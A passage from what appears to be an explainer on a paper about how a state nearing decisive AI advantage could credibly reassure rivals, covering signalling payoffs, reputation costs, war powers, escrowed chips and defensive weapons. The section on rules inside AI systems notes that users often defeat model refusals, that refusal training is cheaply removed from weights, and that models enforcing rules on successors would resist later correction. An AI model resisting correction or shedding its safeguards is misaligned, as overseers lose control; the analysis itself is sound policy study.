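The other difficulty is the type shift problem. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is a trait other states can't observe, which here means how much it would want to exploit its lead. Most models treat type as fixed, but it can change when elections bring in new leaders or when leaders change their minds. No one in government has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would give, so rivals may expect that power to corrupt whoever gets it.

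### The four signals in numbers

In the model that Patell and Guest use, the United States first sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. These illustrative scores show what each outcome is worth to the United States:

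| Outcome | If it is restrained | If it is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **It gains the lead and behaves well** | 10 | 10 |
| **It gains the lead and exploits it** | 10 | 100 |
| **The rival attacks first** | −20 | −20 |

If the rival will attack unless it sees a costly signal, a restrained state would bear a sunk cost of up to 30 to send one, the difference between 10 and −20. An aggressive state would bear up to 120, because it expects to get 100 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from any sunk cost that a restrained state would bear, since an aggressive state would bear it too.

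In a typical crisis, a state can show that it is willing to fight by mobilising its troops, because a bluffing state cares less about the prize and will not sacrifice as much for it. But when states try to show that their intentions are peaceful, the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being left alone, and so has the most reason to make sacrifices to appear peaceful.

The next table shows what the United States would get after sending different signals, if the rival then holds back.

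| Signal | Restrained state behaves well | Aggressive state behaves well | Aggressive state exploits its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost of 25** | −15 | −15 | 75 |
| **Installment costs totalling 25** | −15 | −15 | 75 |
| **Tied hands: penalty of 50 for exploitation** | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| **Tied hands: penalty of 95 for exploitation** | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Reducible cost: deposit of 95, returned for good behaviour** | 10 | 10 | 5 |

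Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, since the state incurs them however it behaves. A penalty for exploitation can work, but a penalty of 50 is too small, because an aggressive state would still get 50 from exploiting its lead, compared with 10 from behaving well. The penalty has to exceed 90, which is how much more the state would gain from exploitation before the penalty. The paper's appendices give the same threshold for a deposit.

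A penalty of 95 removes the rival's need to attack because even an aggressive United States would do better by behaving well. Both kinds of state would accept the penalty, so accepting it doesn't show which kind the United States is, and the rival may still think there is a 50% chance that it is aggressive.

Patell and Guest find one unusual case in which a penalty could reveal an aggressive state. Such a state might fear leaving its lead unused, because the rival could then develop its own powerful AI. If it would rather fight at once than leave its lead unused, and the penalty is at least 120, it will refuse to make the promise. The rival then knows which kind of state it faces, but the result is war. This fear doesn't make sunk costs work as a signal, because a much smaller sunk cost would deter the restrained state than would deter the aggressive one.

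These results assume that both kinds of state lose the same amount by sending a signal, but openness might hurt an aggressive state more. If a restrained state would lose 5 by accepting inspections, but an aggressive one would lose more than 120 because inspectors would expose its plans, only the restrained state would invite them. This is a reason to prefer verification to simply spending money, although inspectors could not expose plans that a future government had not yet made.

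The power shift problem makes an adequate penalty harder to find. If AI raises the value of exploitation from 100 to 1,000, the penalty has to rise from 90 to 990. Other states must also still be able to impose it. If they have only a 40% chance of imposing a penalty of 200, the average penalty is 80, which is less than the 90 needed even with the original scores.

To illustrate the type shift problem, suppose a preventive war would do the rival 30 units of harm, and losing its sovereignty would do it 300. If the rival sees a probability *p* of losing its sovereignty by waiting, its expected harm from waiting is 300*p*, so it should wait only if *p* is at most 30/300, or 10%. Even if today's American government is certainly restrained, the rival will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the government will turn aggressive in time to exploit its lead. If each new president had a 6%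 chance of being aggressive, the rival could wait through one change of president but not two, since the chance that at least one of two new presidents would be aggressive is 1 − 0.94², or about 12%.

That calculation leaves out the penalty, so it applies to new leaders who want dominance enough to accept that penalty. A penalty large enough to deter them too would solve the problem, but nobody can know today how large it would have to be.

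### The price of a broken promise

Breaking a public promise usually damages a country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish each other in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. A country that ruled by force would still lose the chance to lead by being prosperous and admired.

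Evidence about voters is mixed. In one American survey experiment, people disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but a later replication attempt did not find the same effect.

In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) tested how broken promises of peace affect a country's reputation abroad. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. About half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All participants then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

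For China, learning about the earlier commitment lowered the average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe its promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Everyone read about the same kind of build-up, so the lower ratings came from the broken promise rather than more aggressive behaviour.

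A broken promise therefore damages a country's reputation, but perhaps not very much. Takei also asked about support for the policy, trust in the country's government and citizens, and willingness to work with its government. Only three of the eight comparisons across the two countries showed a significant fall, and willingness to cooperate did not fall significantly for either country. He leaves open whether the risk of such damage makes a promise more believable.

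If people elsewhere react as these Americans did, America's rivals would judge a broken American promise most harshly, but they already trust America least. Its allies could withdraw more valuable cooperation but would probably be more forgiving. The experiment was not about AI and surveyed members of the public rather than officials, so it offers only a rough guide.

Takei mentions President Kennedy's public pledge in 1962 not to invade Cuba, which helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis by making a settlement with the Soviet Union possible. But the Soviet Union could still retaliate if Kennedy broke his word, whereas a state with a decisive advantage would not face that danger.

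### Diplomacy and appointments

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures because they expect each to be inadequate alone. None of the measures needs a major technical breakthrough. Diplomacy is the easiest to start. If American officials stress the same peaceful aims for years, they give a rival some evidence of what they want. They can also point out benefits that the rival would share, such as cures for diseases, and negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices.

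Regular talks help with the type shift problem because they give the rival fresh evidence about each new government. Washington may also learn from them whether its reassurance is working. But an aggressive government would say the same things, so the rival might not believe Washington, and Washington might discover this only when the rival attacked.

The president could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty, particularly to posts that oversee secret weapons. Foreign governments may find it hard to judge what these people believe, power could change them, and the next president could replace them all. Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen, that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, explicitly covered only their time in office.

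### Rules inside AI systems

A developer's model specification sets out how its model should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers would train their models to follow it. A model might, for example, refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government.

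The government could strengthen the signal with internal rules. It could require a public process to change the specification, audit any removal of the sovereignty rule, and let as few people as possible use a model without that rule. An official who wanted to misuse the model would then face more obstacles, and more people might find out. Money spent on making models follow their specifications would be a weaker signal, because governments and developers want obedient models anyway.

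American policy has moved away from restraint. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over limits on Claude, and it could do the same to a developer that trains its model to refuse orders that violate foreign sovereignty.

A sovereignty rule would be much stronger if nobody could remove it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it extremely difficult or impossible to violate other states' sovereignty later. American models might lack the abilities that could bring decisive advantage, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or they might have them but refuse to use them, even for their operators. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would have no reason to fear American intentions.

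But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent. The rival would also need proof that the guarantee held for the known models and that no secret models existed. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse, so the rival would have to know that nobody had altered the model since the inspection.

A guarantee might fail even if every model complied with it. An AI system that worked only on peaceful research could invent a technology that the armed forces then used without the system's help. To prevent this, developers might have to forbid much useful science. Chips that block forbidden work may take several years to develop and would not solve this problem either.

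A model could also help build a successor that had no such guarantee. Developers might train each model to refuse to help unless its successor carried the same rule, but these models would then resist later correction. That could be disastrous if the rule turned out to be mistaken or if somebody used the same method to make a malicious rule permanent.

### Secret weapons and war powers

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, which have unusually strict secrecy rules. The defence secretary can waive some of the normal reporting to Congress, so that only a few senior members and staff of the defence and intelligence committees learn the details. Patell and Guest suggest ending these waivers for weapons developed with AI. The department could also declare that it would use such weapons only to respond to aggression, and it could include its head of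 policy, who helps oversee the programmes, in talks with rivals.

More oversight would make it harder for a small group to prepare an attack in secret. It would do less to reassure China directly, since American legislators could not reveal what they had seen. China would have to trust them to object to an attack and to have enough influence to stop it.

Congress could also take more control over decisions to use force. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents often order limited attacks without asking. They must report such an attack within 48 hours and normally end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the executive argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to air strikes on Libya because they were not "hostilities".

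These deadlines offer little protection against a weapon that could win within hours. Patell and Guest want Congress at least to require consultation before the first use of force against a foreign state. They warn that careless wording could defeat the purpose. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. An AI system might attack without any soldiers and finish within a day.

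The rules for covert action leave further gaps. A president normally has to inform the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can inform only eight senior legislators. The president can also wait until afterward to inform the committees, as long as it is "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. Congress could set a firm deadline and make it harder to keep the full committees uninformed.

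A law would survive a change of leadership better than a presidential promise, because the next president could not simply revoke it. But a president who expected total dominance might ignore the law, and Congress might approve an attack. War powers reform would therefore reassure a rival only if it thought the president and Congress were unlikely to turn aggressive at the same time.

### Deposits abroad

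In an escrow arrangement, an independent party holds assets until agreed conditions are met. The United States could place money or other resources in escrow and lose them if it attacked a rival's sovereignty. This would be a reducible cost, and its size would not depend on how voters or other countries reacted to a broken promise.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States deposit AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise not to attack. If the host had to return them on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. But Americans could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit would not have to end.

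The size of the deposit is harder to settle. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a hidden training run would cost about $3 billion, roughly 1% of what large American technology companies spent on infrastructure in 2025. Losing them would hardly deter a government that expected to dominate the world, and Congress would be unlikely to approve a deposit large enough to do so. The chips would also lose value as better ones appeared.

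Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A richer country could not simply buy replacements for these, though a leader bent on conquest may not care much about losing them.

A dominant United States might also take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so American forces would have to strike both places at once. That would be harder, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it.

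The United States would need protection from the host as well. China might press the host to seize the chips even if the United States had done nothing wrong. Both powers would have to trust the same third country to judge whether a violation had occurred, and that country would have to be strong enough to resist them both.

### Defensive weapons and automatic penalties

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in the 1980s. These are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as a missile that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. If most American weapons worked this way, the United States could defend itself but not strike first.

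A rival would have to confirm that the limits worked, that American engineers could not remove them, and that no replacement weapons existed. The weapons' test for whether an attack had occurred would also have to be very hard to fool. American officers might fake an attack on their own country to unlock the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have a reason to propose a test it secretly knew how to fool.

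Geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places, would be easier because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile that disables itself on entering an enemy's airspace. Such a missile could not be used to start a war against that enemy or to retaliate, so the United States would have to give up part of its nuclear deterrent.

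With automatic degradation, weapons would work normally, but the United States would automatically incur a penalty if it struck first. For example, a device might cut the power to crucial military data centres or lock AI systems for an agreed period. The UN Security Council resolution on the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement is a partial precedent. Under it, if a participant reported a serious violation, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to continue their suspension.

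An enemy could exploit this arrangement by faking an American first strike to disable the country's defences. A manual override would reduce the danger, but the American government could also use it during a real first strike. The United States might also build new AI systems or weapons outside the scheme. It could face a penalty for this, but only if others found out.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they do not claim that it should. They propose deposits, active shields and automatic penalties for a future in which preventive war looks likely enough to justify drastic measures.

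### When the rival is unsure

The obstacles are greatest if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Real rivals may doubt that such an advantage is technically possible or that the United States will gain it, and may be unsure about American intentions.

The rival in the earlier example will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of losing its sovereignty. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American measures must persuade it that the chance of aggression is at most 10%. But it might think there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible and, if so, a 40% chance that the United States will achieve it. It can then wait even if it sees a 50% chance that a dominant United States would be aggressive, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%.

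In this second case, modest measures that lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of American aggression from 60% to 45% would cut the total risk from 12% to 9% and avert an attack. The same measures would not prevent an attack if the rival were certain of American dominance.

The rival has good reasons to be unsure. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that even a perfect missile defence would not stop a country from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientists would have to test discoveries, and factories would have to make new products. No single moment would then give one country complete dominance.

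A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance for only a limited time. It may not even want to stop the American project. In the same volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans go first, steal or copy their work, and then put it to better use.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He recognises that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and stronger protection for important infrastructure. These measures would make each country less dependent on the other's word. However, a rival may find it hard to tell whether heavy investment is meant to avoid falling behind or to win.

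These are all reasons to start early. A sudden breakthrough could convince the rival of American dominance much faster than Congress could pass a law or engineers could develop a way to inspect AI systems.

### Objections to restraint

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from reassuring its adversaries, though some Americans would see any reassurance as a concession, because even a war it won could do it enormous harm. It would have to give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to improve its chances of winning one.

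This is a good answer for measures such as war powers reform, but it does less to justify defensive weapons that an enemy could jam. Patell and Guest also acknowledge that once the United States could make binding promises, rivals might demand commitments that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

Another objection is that the proposals mainly address the government, while private companies are building the most advanced AI. But the government can buy what those companies build, and rivals may assume close ties even where none exist. The Pentagon's contracts and the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models make that assumption harder to dismiss.

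The most serious objection is that no state would trust such a promise. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended mutual assured AI malfunction in AI Frontiers before the restraint paper appeared. They argued that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage against a rival's artificial superintelligence (ASI) project, and that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest answer that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust.

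*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the sceptical case more fully. Treaties usually hold because other countries can punish violators, but by definition they cannot meaningfully constrain a state with a decisive advantage. The post suggests better lie detectors, which could test whether leaders meant to keep their promises, and AI systems that would not help their own country to overpower others. However, a lie detector could not reveal what the next president will want. The second idea is a foreclosure guarantee, so it has the same technical problems as other such guarantees.

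The sceptics are right that the measures available now would not be enough to reassure a rival that is certain of American dominance. Their argument is much weaker for a rival that has doubts and needs only a little reassurance to keep waiting.

Some of the measures could also increase the fear they are meant to reduce. If the Pentagon publishes special rules for secret weapons developed with AI, China may infer that such weapons are close. Changes to its directive on autonomous weapons could have the same effect. Patell and Guest think the benefits of the new secrecy rules probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by applying the rules to all its secret weapons, so that they revealed nothing specific about AI.

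The strategy may also be aimed at the less likely kind of preventive war, in which the lagging country attacks to stop its rival from gaining a monopoly on AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war unlikely overall, but think the leading country is more likely to attack, to preserve its monopoly. A promise to respect China's survival would not clearly rule out an American strike on Chinese data centres, so the United States might also have to promise, as Mazarr proposes, to leave China's AI projects alone.
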